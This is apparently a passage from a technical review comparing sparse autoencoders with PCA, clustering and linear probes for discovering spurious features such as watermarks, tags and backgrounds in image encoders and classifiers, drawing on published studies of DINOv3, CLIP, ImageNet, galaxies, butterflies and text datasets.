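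K-means had the lowest coverage of all despite its 16,384 clusters, but this is only weak evidence that size alone is not enough. With so many clusters, high coverage is almost impossible for k-means. Each patch belongs only to its nearest cluster, so the average cluster holds 0.006% of the patches. A class that fills 1% of all patches would need about 160 clusters of average size, each with less than 1% of the class. To reach an average precision of 0.3, a cluster whose patches are 80% correct would have to contain more than a third of the class. With a few hundred clusters, k-means might have covered more classes.

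Purity is a better guide to what a reviewer of those clusters would see. K-means had a purity of 0.795, above the ReLU SAE's 0.748 and level with the best SAE. At that purity, about 13 of the 16 patches share a label. If 13 of 16 patches showed the same watermark, a reviewer would notice it, even if the cluster contained too small a fraction of the watermarked patches in the data to be a good detector. The drawback is that the reviewer might see the same object in dozens of other clusters.

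One published example is less favourable to k-means, whose best cluster for "person" responds to roads. The probe's weight can be negative, so this cluster may have scored best because it shows where people are absent, while the clusters that do show people were each too small to reduce the loss as much. A reviewer who went through the clusters without labels might still have found people in some of them.

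### The encoder matters as much as the method

The SAE results depend heavily on the encoder and the layer. In the large DINOv3 model, Matryoshka SAEs covered 7.9% of the classes at layer 14, the same share as PCA at its best layer, and 45% at layer 24, the last layer. Their coverage at the last layer was 24.5% for the smallest DINOv3 model tested and 43% for the middle one.

Class coverage fell most when Beattie and colleagues switched to Perception Encoder, which, like CLIP, learns from pairs of images and texts. The Matryoshka TopK SAE's coverage fell from 57.6% of classes on DINOv3 to 9.2% (about 14 classes) on Perception Encoder, where its purity was 0.557 and its mean average precision 0.110. Its reconstruction error of 0.120 was the lowest of any SAE they report for the large models, so the low coverage was not simply a failure to fit the activations.

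Beattie and colleagues suggest that training on images alone produces activations that are easier to decompose into sparse concepts. The experiment used only one encoder of each kind, so it cannot separate that explanation from others. The choice of layer could also matter, since Perception Encoder's developers have reported that its best embeddings are not at its output. Patches may also be the wrong place to look, because image-text training compares whole images with whole texts and so shapes individual patches less directly.

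Beattie and colleagues report no PCA, k-means or matrix factorization results for Perception Encoder. PCA might drop as much as the SAE does there, leaving the SAE ahead, or it might hold steady and match the SAE. The missing results matter because many of the spurious features that worry auditors, such as logos and captions inside the picture, are associated with CLIP, another vision-language encoder. The ADE20K comparison therefore supports using SAEs to find objects in DINOv3 patches, but it doesn't test whether they have an advantage on a vision-language encoder.

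### Fish and butterflies

Beattie and colleagues ran two further experiments that are closer to real discovery, though both concern anatomy rather than spurious features. They trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested them on 4,600 others in which annotators had marked ten body parts. Seven of the ten parts had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3, and the mean was 0.543.

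The weaker recovery of body parts that fill few patches suggests that small watermarks may also be hard to find, although the metric may explain some of the gap. A random ranking scores about the class's share of patches, so a rare part starts from a lower baseline and needs a more selective latent to reach the same score. A part can also be rare in patches but common in images. Nearly every fish photograph contains an eye, for example, but the eye fills very little of it. The fish results therefore don't separate small cues from uncommon ones, a distinction an auditor would want.

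The butterfly experiment tackles the problem of choosing among thousands of latents. The look-alike subspecies belong to two species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images and took each latent's highest value anywhere in an image. Their ranking score is

$$\text{selectivity}=2\left|\frac{U}{n_1n_2}-\frac12\right|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the two subspecies and $U$ is the Mann-Whitney statistic. The fraction $U/(n_1n_2)$ is the probability that a random image of one subspecies has a higher value than a random image of the other, counting a tie as half. If that probability is 0.95 or 0.05, selectivity is 0.9.

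The expert who examined the top five latents for each pair was also a co-author. In all three pairs the top latent matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart, as did 12 of the 15 latents overall. The number of separate discoveries was much smaller:

- For the first pair, three latents responded to the fringe of the hindwing. Two others may have responded to the shape of a red patch, but their activations were too diffuse for the expert to count them.
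- All five latents for the second pair responded to the same black bar or stripes on the hindwing.
- In the third pair, four latents responded to the position of the red patch on the forewing. The fifth responded to a white patch that is not a well-documented difference between these two subspecies.

Fifteen inspections confirmed three known traits and produced a few leads. Some of the repetition comes from the design, because the top five latents could come from several SAEs trained with different settings, and each SAE may have had its own latent for the same trait. Merging latents that are active on the same images would free most of the inspections for other traits. The ranking also turned up a labelling error, as the highest-scoring *melpomene* image for one latent was actually an *erato*.

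This is good evidence that a ranking based only on subspecies labels can bring a relevant latent to the top, but not that the latent has to come from an SAE. Selectivity needs only one number per image, so researchers could rank PCA components or distances to k-means centres the same way. Beattie and colleagues report no such comparison for the butterflies or the fish. Running it would take little effort and would test surfacing much more directly than the ADE20K scores do.

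### Galaxies at an equal inspection budget

A study of galaxy images makes a fairer comparison because it gives PCA and the SAE the same number of candidates. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, used images from the Euclid space telescope and labels from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer questions about galaxy shapes. They took the first 5 or 64 principal components and the 5 or 64 most frequently active latents of a Matryoshka SAE. For each component or latent, they computed the rank correlation with every Galaxy Zoo label and kept the largest absolute value. The table gives the averages of these values.

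| Encoder | Candidates | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on volunteers' labels | 5 | 0.618 | 0.402 |
| Trained on volunteers' labels | 64 | 0.176 | 0.296 |
| Trained on images alone | 5 | 0.455 | 0.589 |
| Trained on images alone | 64 | 0.434 | 0.523 |

The SAE did better in three of the four comparisons, and PCA won with five candidates on the encoder trained with labels. Training on the volunteers' answers should make the main differences between galaxy types account for much of the variance, which would explain PCA's win. By 64 candidates, PCA had fallen well behind on that encoder, so a reviewer with time to check about sixty would do better with the SAE. Wu and Walmsley say that PCA's components became unidentifiable after about the thirtieth. Some of the SAE's latents responded to features not covered by Galaxy Zoo's questions, such as dust lanes in galaxies seen edge-on.

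The averages may overstate the SAE's lead, because they include repeated matches to the same label. Principal component scores are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with any single label sum to at most 1. This limit is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. An average of 0.434 over 64 components must therefore involve at least about a dozen different labels. SAE latents have no such limit, and in principle all 64 could match the same label. Counting the distinct labels each method matched would show whether repetition inflates the SAE's average.

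The encoder trained on images alone, by filling in pictures with 90% of their area hidden, is the more interesting case for an audit. On this encoder, both PCA and the SAE responded mainly to imaging artifacts such as saturated stars and ghost images. Most of the strongly matching labels were ones volunteers use to report image problems. These artifacts would be spurious features for a galaxy-shape classifier if they correlated with the classes, but Wu and Walmsley did not test whether any classifier relied on them. This is still the closest any of these comparisons with PCA comes to spurious features. With 64 candidates, the SAE scored 0.523 and PCA 0.434, but PCA also found artifacts without any labels.

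### Spurious features in CLIP

Other researchers have used SAEs to look for spurious features directly. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 latents on the summary vector that CLIP computes for each image. They wanted to know which latents affect CLIP's output as well as what each one responds to. If $y$ is the similarity between an image and a text prompt, and $a_j$ is the value of latent $j$, they estimate that latent's relevance as

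$$R_j\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

which approximates how much $y$ would fall if the latent were set to zero. To check the estimate, they switched off latents in order of relevance. The similarity between images and their class names fell faster than when they ordered latents by activation alone or by how well the latent's direction matched the text.

They then used relevance to choose which latents a person would inspect. For each ImageNet class, they measured the mean and standard deviation of each latent's relevance on training images of that class. They looked for images from other classes that CLIP confidently matched to the class name, and flagged any latent whose relevance on those images was more than three standard deviations above its mean. The search used class labels but no labels for spurious features, so it counts as a label-free audit with task labels.

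It revealed over 220 failure cases, but not all of them are spurious visual features. The total also includes words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat") and writing inside the image. In a separate search for strongly active latents that matched none of the ImageNet-21k class names, Dreyer and colleagues found latents for watermarks, image captions and car logos. That search needed only a list of expected concepts, and its results are a fair example of what SAE supporters hope for. However, the search used activation as a stand-in for relevance, so a latent for watermarks shows only that CLIP encodes them.

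Their skin-cancer case provides much stronger evidence, because changing the images confirmed that the model relied on a specific cue the SAE had suggested. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the vectors of a CLIP model for skin images, and two of the most relevant SAE latents responded to red or pink backgrounds. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had been treating redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Retraining with random shifts along the red latent's direction reduced the loss of melanoma accuracy from about 21 percentage points to 5. The added red may also have changed how the lesions looked, so the background alone might not account for the whole effect.

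Dreyer and colleagues compared their SAE with PCA on the number of different concepts, not on finding failures. After naming each latent or component with its closest text label, they counted 5,363 distinct labels for the SAE and fewer than 500 for PCA. The SAE had 17,455 latents that were active often enough to count, or about one distinct label for every three latents. PCA can have at most 1,024 components on a CLIP model of this size, so fewer than 500 labels could still mean a similar or better rate per candidate. The count supports the claim that an SAE contains more concepts, but it doesn't show that a reviewer who inspects a fixed number of candidates would find more of them.

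Most latents were also hard to interpret, judging by how similar their top images were to each other. This similarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the latent activated on those images. Sorting latents by peak activation should therefore save a reviewer some time, although a faint but important cue would end up far down the list.

### Gender cues in CelebA

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) introduces a different kind of Matryoshka SAE for CLIP. It keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for several values of $k$ and trains on all the resulting reconstructions together, instead of nesting portions of the dictionary. With small $k$ the SAE has to represent an image by its main concepts, and with larger $k$ it can add detail.

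Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP vectors of the celebrity portraits in CelebA. They found that a latent for beards was statistically linked to the male class, one for blonde hair to the female class and one for glasses weakly to the male class. They then increased each latent, decoded the result and gave it to the classifier, whose predictions moved towards the linked class. This shows that the classifier responds to these latents, at least for the two example portraits, one female and one male. Glasses and hair colour are spurious cues for gender, while a beard is real evidence.

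None of the three was an unknown feature, though. Zaigrajew and colleagues worked with latents they could match to a common word, and only 140 of the 6,144 passed all their checks. This filter makes the results easy to read, but it would discard a latent for a mark with no everyday name.

They compared their SAE only with other SAEs. It reconstructed CLIP's image vectors with an error of 0.7% while 83% of its latents were zero. The remaining 17% amounts to about 1,050 active latents for a vector with 768 coordinates, so PCA with all 768 components would reconstruct the same vector perfectly with fewer active entries. The figures show an improvement over earlier SAEs but don't measure whether the SAE finds more cues than PCA.

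### Tracing cues through the layers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the search with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. While an SAE reconstructs one layer's activations, a cross-layer transcoder takes them as input and uses a sparse set of features to predict what that layer and later ones will compute. Its weights therefore describe how strongly an early feature feeds a later one. Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together, so that connections the network rarely uses count for less. Switching off the ten features with the strongest connections to a class lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22% on average over 50 ImageNet classes, while switching off random features did not lower it.

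One sparse autoencoder method searches for spurious features by looking for those with a strong connection to a class but low co-activation with it, because a model should not depend heavily on something that seldom appears with the object. On an ImageNet classifier, a vision transformer trained with class labels, this picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". These two results therefore concern a finished classifier rather than a general-purpose encoder.

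A serious flaw in the rule is that it can classify a spurious feature as causal when the feature appears in most images of a class. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set, for example, most pneumothorax images contain a chest drain. A feature for the drain would have both a strong connection and high co-activation, so Chen and colleagues' scheme would classify it as causal. They try to avoid this by measuring co-activation on images from three different datasets, hoping that a bias in one will be absent from the others. For chest X-rays, that would require images of untreated patients, which the original data lacked.

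In a test on Waterbirds with CLIP, switching off a sparse dictionary's features that were specific to one type of background raised accuracy on waterbirds pictured against land from 48% to 71%. The same procedure reached only 53% and 56% with two kinds of SAE, and 60% with SpLiCE, which describes CLIP vectors using a fixed list of words. The procedure requires knowing which training images have water or land behind the bird, so it doesn't surface unknown spurious features. The results do show that one kind of sparse dictionary can work much better than another on the same spurious feature.

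Chen and colleagues did not run PCA or clustering in the Waterbirds test, and they report no results from either method for the graffiti and the bird feeders. They support those two discoveries by noting that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported the same cues in 2023. Neuhaus and colleagues had found them by applying PCA to one class at a time.

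## The case that PCA and clustering are enough

Researchers used clustering and PCA to find spurious features in image classifiers before SAEs became common in vision research. An auditor needs a short list of suspicious cues for each class, and these simpler methods have produced such lists with a modest amount of human work. SAEs matched far more object classes on ADE20K, but an auditor doesn't need a direction for every object in a scene.

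### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. It used Fisher vectors, an image representation older than today's deep networks. To see what it relied on, they applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's output $f(x)$ among the input pixels so that the relevances $R_p$ satisfy

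$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

The resulting heatmaps for horse photographs often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the photographs had a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the horse prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

A person reading individual heatmaps had found the tag. To avoid reading them all, the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

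1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others, and link the similar ones in a graph.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph. A large gap between them suggests how many distinct groups there are.
4. Cluster the heatmaps, draw the groups in two dimensions and have a person inspect them.

SpRAy needs class labels and a trained classifier, but no labels for the tag. For horses, it produced four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag on portrait photographs, and the tag on landscape ones. The last two groups showed the same cue in different positions. Since the researchers already knew about the tag, this result shows only that SpRAy could have found it.

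Their aeroplane result is better evidence. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of a second classifier, a deep network, without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes. SpRAy then found a group of images whose heatmaps highlighted the padding along the borders, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, confirming that the network relied on it. Clustering had therefore already found a previously unknown spurious feature in 2019.

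Later work made SpRAy easier to use on large datasets. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots the coordinates that spectral clustering computes, so a reviewer can see the structure without first choosing the number of clusters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the analysis on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, and finds two clean clusters, one for colour and one for shape. This is an easy test because half of the class has the cue.

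An advantage of clustering heatmaps rather than activations is that the groups reflect what the classifier used, not merely what it encoded. But a heatmap only shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, not which features in those parts mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that in user tests, such maps helped people identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. A tag in a corner is a simple case, but a colour shift across the whole image would probably be harder to recognise.

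### PCA on one ImageNet class at a time

The largest search of this kind is by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, who applied PCA to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For an image $x$, let $\phi(x)$ be the activation in the classifier's last hidden layer and $w_k$ the weights that turn it into a score for class $k$. They multiply the two coordinate by coordinate,

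$$\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x),$$

so that the coordinates of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then run PCA on $\psi_k$ over the training images of class $k$. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average and $v_l$ the $l$-th component, that component contributes

$$\alpha_l(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the score, where $v_{lj}$ is the $j$-th coordinate of $v_l$. Multiplying by $w_k$ changes what PCA looks for. A coordinate that varies a lot but has almost no weight for the class barely affects the components.

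The network has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect, so the researchers took the 128 with the highest variance. For each one, they started from a plain grey picture and altered it to raise $\alpha_l$, which produces an image of whatever the component responds to. They kept the ten components whose images the classifier most confidently assigned to the class. Generating these images requires a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise.

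A machine-learning researcher then looked at the generated image for each component, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The first reviewer marked 337 components, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them. That is about one spurious feature for every 31 components inspected, or 25 per hour of the first reviewer's time.

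The second component for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of that class's training images. If all classes were the same size, those images would make up only 0.015% of ImageNet, so searching within classes helped a great deal.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested for reliance on spurious cues in real photographs, searching a collection of nine million images for pictures that contained the cue but not the class object. Their classifier and three ordinary ones all labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and graffiti without trains as freight cars. They predicted "hummingbird" even for some pictures of a bee on a feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Because the researchers searched for failures, these pictures show that the cue alone can trigger the prediction but not how often it does.

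An earlier search of the five most important neurons for each class reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, under weaker criteria. It missed the bird feeder because the top neurons for "hummingbird" responded to very similar pictures. PCA's components must be orthogonal, which made the first five more varied. This variety can also be an advantage over SAEs when only a few features can be inspected. In the butterfly experiment, all five top SAE latents for one pair of subspecies responded to the same wing markings.

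### Clustering a model's errors

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. *Domino* (2022) runs a classifier on labelled, held-out images and embeds them with CLIP. A mixture model then groups images that have nearby embeddings and similar mispredictions. The method searches a collection of phrases for those whose CLIP embeddings best match each group, and a person judges whether the resulting description makes sense. It uses task labels and the model's predictions, but no labels for the cue. It needs held-out images because a deep network fits its training data too well to make many informative mistakes there (Yu, Zou and colleagues, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, 2025).

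Researchers usually score these methods by how well they recover groups that are known in advance, so there is no count of real discoveries to compare with the 322 from ImageNet. The standard score is precision@10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Domino scored 52% both on groups defined by a rare subclass and on groups with noisy labels. It scored only 36% on groups created by a correlation between the label and another attribute, which are the closest to spurious features. Their own method links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP space, then looks for a set of images with high loss and many links between them. It raised the score on the correlation groups, but only to 47%.

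*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider comparison on four datasets with known spurious features or underrepresented groups. The table shows the results for ordinary classifiers. The first number in each cell is precision@10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered group that belongs to the known group.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | k-means |
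|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Plain k-means did very badly, but it clustered images by similarity alone, with 2 to 20 clusters and no information about errors. GEORGE also uses clustering, but it reduces the activations to two dimensions and clusters each class separately. Its precision was at least 0.33 on every dataset, so a few simple changes seem to make clustering much more useful. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found chest drains by clustering one class at a time.

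Domino's Waterbirds result shows why the two scores should be considered separately. About half of the ten most typical images in its cluster came from the right group, so a reviewer would probably notice the pattern. But only 5% of the whole cluster came from that group, so anyone who used the cluster to count affected images or retrain the classifier would be working almost entirely with the wrong images.

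Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, blame such mixed groups on the embedding space, where many attributes are entangled. They also criticize confusing automatic descriptions, such as "a photo of setup by banana". In their alternative, a multimodal language model proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image. A search algorithm finds the combinations of tags where the classifier does worst, ignoring any with fewer than ten images. They report finding about 500 error groups for CLIP. The table gives their criticism some support, because HiBug2's groups were purer than Domino's on three of the four datasets. But Domino's most typical images were more accurate on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Tagging also works only for cues that the language model can name.

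Konforti and colleagues' method scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on precision@10, but it depends on classifiers trained with labelled concepts. On Waterbirds, those concepts include the background, which is the spurious feature itself. The scores therefore don't show what clustering could achieve in an audit without labels.

### Why an error group is not a spurious feature

A cue that helps on the test data may cause no errors there, which leaves error-based methods nothing to find. Suppose a classifier treats a bird feeder as evidence of a hummingbird. It could then see a hummingbird where there is only a feeder, or miss a hummingbird that has no feeder nearby. If every test image with a feeder also contains a hummingbird, and the classifier also recognises the bird itself, it makes neither mistake during testing. It fails only after deployment, when someone photographs a feeder with no hummingbird.

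Neuhaus and colleagues call this a spurious class extension and note that monitoring test performance cannot reveal it. They contrast it with a cue that two classes share. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats. Those mistakes appear in the test data, so clustering the errors could find them. The chest drain also caused visible errors, because the test set included patients without one.

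Some error groups involve no spurious feature. On MNIST-Sum, Konforti and colleagues found a group in which the classifier misread a "3" on the right as a "2". On Waterbirds, where the background is the planted cue, their classifier correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. One group of failures also involved the bird's size, since about 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized were waterbirds. An auditor who clusters errors will therefore find ordinary confusions along with spurious features and has to separate them.

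SpRAy and class-wise PCA avoid the first problem because they don't need the classifier to make mistakes. Both examine how it reaches its answers, including correct ones, so they could find cues that had been helping it.

### The same equation with different constraints

Defenders of simple methods can also point out that the mathematics is closely related. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write all the methods as one problem,

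$$\min_{U,V}\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2,$$

where the rows of $A$ are activations, the columns of $V$ are concept directions and $U$ records how much of each concept an activation contains. Each method adds its own constraints on $U$ and $V$. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), for example, forbids negative values in both, whereas the semi-nonnegative version tested on ADE20K constrains only $U$. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes the same point, that unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints". That does not make them interchangeable, though, since the constraints decide which directions come out.

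Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes and three networks. The concepts were ordinary visual ones, with 20 per class, judging by the k-means sparsity score. These are the results for one network, a ResNet50.

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Instability across subsets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
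| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The order was the same on the other two networks. To measure stability, the researchers ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, then matched and compared the resulting directions. PCA reconstructed the activations best but was the least stable, so two auditors with different samples of the same class could get different components. NMF reconstructed them almost as well and was much more stable, and the researchers chose it for the rest of their work. One concept it found for "espresso" was the cup's handle, the sort of cue an auditor would want to check.

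An SAE appears in the general equation and in a figure of example concepts for rabbits, but not in the numerical comparison. The results therefore support NMF over PCA and k-means for small sets of concepts, but provide no evidence on whether any of the three methods can replace an SAE.

### How far the methods agree on Reddit posts

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, compares an SAE's features directly with those from PCA and k-means, but on text and without any spurious features. Dai, Garcia and colleagues used an SAE with 128 latents, four of them active per post, to track topics in 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. To check whether their findings depended on the SAE, they also ran k-means with 128 clusters and PCA with 64 components, treating the positive and negative ends of each component as separate features.

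To match features, they computed the cosine similarity between each pair's activations over all posts. They then shuffled the activations of one method's features across posts, found the best matching with the other method's features, and repeated this many times. They used the similarities that arose by chance to set a threshold, and counted any real pair above it as linked. Two features linked only to each other were a one-to-one match. Where several features were linked on both sides, an algorithm picked the best one-to-one pairs and counted the remaining links as splits or merges.

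| Compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE features in splits or merges | SAE features with no match | Other method's features with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83 | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 | 8 |

K-means left only 6 of the SAE's 128 features unmatched, and PCA left 10. They also produced about as many features that the SAE lacked. Dai and colleagues conclude that their analysis reflects stable structure in the data rather than a peculiarity of SAEs. This is a good argument for using whichever method is easiest to survey what people discuss on a forum.

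The standard for a match is low, however, because a pair only has to be more similar than chance. Two unrelated features that are each active, at constant strength, on 3% of posts have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. If they share a tenth of their posts, the similarity is 0.10, even though most posts that activate one don't activate the other. The k-means scores are also hard to compare with SAE activations. The scores are negative squared distances and the activations are never negative, so their cosine similarity can't be positive unless the distances are rescaled first, and the choice of scale could affect which pairs count as matches.

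Agreement on common themes also doesn't show agreement on rare artifacts. With four of 128 latents active per post, the average latent is active on about 4,300 posts. A peculiar signature in 0.1% of posts would appear in only 137, and an SAE this small would probably not give it a latent. If the SAE misses a rare artifact, the test can't show that PCA misses it too. Training also gave more weight to posts with many votes and comments, which favours themes the community cared about. Finally, every feature counts equally in the table. If one of the six unmatched features were a watermark, the overlap would still be 95%, even though k-means would have missed the feature an auditor needed to find.

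All three methods in the study found some fairly uncommon themes, such as posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, which made up 0.7% of the total in January 2023 and 3.0% in November 2025. But a post about therapy is usually about it throughout, so the topic should have a large effect on the embedding. A small watermark on a photograph may change the embedding much less.

### Replies from the other side

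The main objection to the older successes is that SpRAy, class-wise PCA and Domino all need class labels and a trained classifier, and someone auditing a new encoder has neither. The auditor could borrow a labelled dataset such as ImageNet, train a linear classifier on the encoder's activations and run PCA on each class. That would take little compute, but it would find only cues that correlate with the borrowed classes. In practice the objection applies to SAEs too, since the butterfly search used subspecies labels and Dreyer and colleagues used class labels to find CLIP's failures. However, an auditor can reuse one trained SAE dictionary with many later sets of labels, whereas class-wise PCA must be rerun for each set.

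Mixed clusters are a more basic limitation. K-means assigns each image to only one cluster, so a horse photograph that contains both a hurdle and a source tag can be grouped by one or the other, but not both. A reviewer can still notice a cue in a mixed cluster if the most typical images share it, as Domino's often did. Using the cluster to detect the cue in other images is much less reliable.

Principal components can combine several cues or split one cue between them, and both happened in the hummingbird example. The generated image for the bird-feeder component looked like red flowers, and many of the photographs with high scores showed red flowers and no feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues had to search another site by name to find enough feeders. The next component responded to parts of the feeder in a further 15% of the training images. An SAE might have separated feeders from flowers, but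 feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and the classifier itself may hardly distinguish the two.

Mixing flowers and feeders in one component did little harm here, because neither is evidence of a hummingbird. Mixing would do more harm if a component combined a spurious feature with the object itself, since removing the component would also remove real evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues deleted the positive contribution of every spurious component from the class scores. They then measured how well the predicted probability separated real class images from images that contained only the spurious feature. The average AUC over 100 classes rose from 0.630 to 0.763. When they transferred the same components to a classifier built on CLIP, the average AUC rose only from 0.912 to 0.914.

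The original classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, which could mean that the components contained some real evidence. But the researchers found that several of the new errors were on images where cropping had cut out the object, such as a hockey puck, and the classifier had been getting them right by relying on the spurious feature.

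## The case for probes on known features and dictionaries on unknown ones

The comparisons so far treat SAEs and simpler methods as alternatives for the same task. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the task, and that SAEs should be reserved for unknown concepts. They developed this argument to explain why SAEs for language models did badly in some tests and well in others, and most of their evidence concerns text.

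### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Their first premise is that the published failures all concern known concepts, which the experimenters had chosen beforehand. SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting a given concept in a text, at steering a language model towards it and at making a model forget a dangerous subject. Wu and colleagues, for example, started from a list of 500 concepts. An SAE detected them less well than four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

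The second premise is that in the successful uses of SAEs, the concepts found were themselves the result. To learn what makes people engage with news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, kept the latents that predicted engagement and asked a language model to describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or prompting a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Movva also co-led *Position*, so the study is not independent support.

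Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. Radiologists know what a chest drain is, but it is still unknown in this sense until someone suspects that the classifier uses it.

The third premise is that an unreliable latent can lead to a useful discovery. A latent that misses most watermarked images may still show a reviewer the watermark. The reviewer can then label a few hundred images by hand and check whether watermarks predict the class, without using the latent. Peng and colleagues conclude that poor detection scores are no reason to avoid SAEs for discovery.

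This safety net catches latents that mislead the reviewer, but it can't catch a cue that has no latent at all. Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection scores by the information that an SAE loses, and the same loss can hide a cue from a reviewer. If $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation $x$, and $r=x-\hat{x}$ is the part it leaves out, then for any linear probe with weights $w$

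$$\langle w,x\rangle=\langle w,\hat{x}\rangle+\langle w,r\rangle.$$

A probe on the original activation can use both terms, while a probe on the reconstruction can use only the first. If a watermark mainly affects $r$, the probe on the reconstruction will detect it poorly, and a reviewer who reads every latent will probably miss it too. So detection failures carry over to discovery when the cause is a missing latent, but not when the latent exists and is unreliable.

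### Probes on 113 text datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the most thorough of the negative tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 text datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B and took its activation at the last token of each text.

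Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. The researchers hoped that using a short list of meaningful latents would keep the probe from fitting noise, especially with little data or bad labels. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using the raw activations.

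The main test measures what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to this set of baselines. For each dataset, the researchers picked the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes included. Choosing by validation score matters because someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will often find a winner by luck. Subhash and Josh, the lead researchers, recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until the researchers stopped choosing by test score.

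| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training texts | Baselines with and without SAE probes | Slightly worse with SAE probes, which won the validation choice on 14 of 113 datasets |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" texts | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No gain |
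| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

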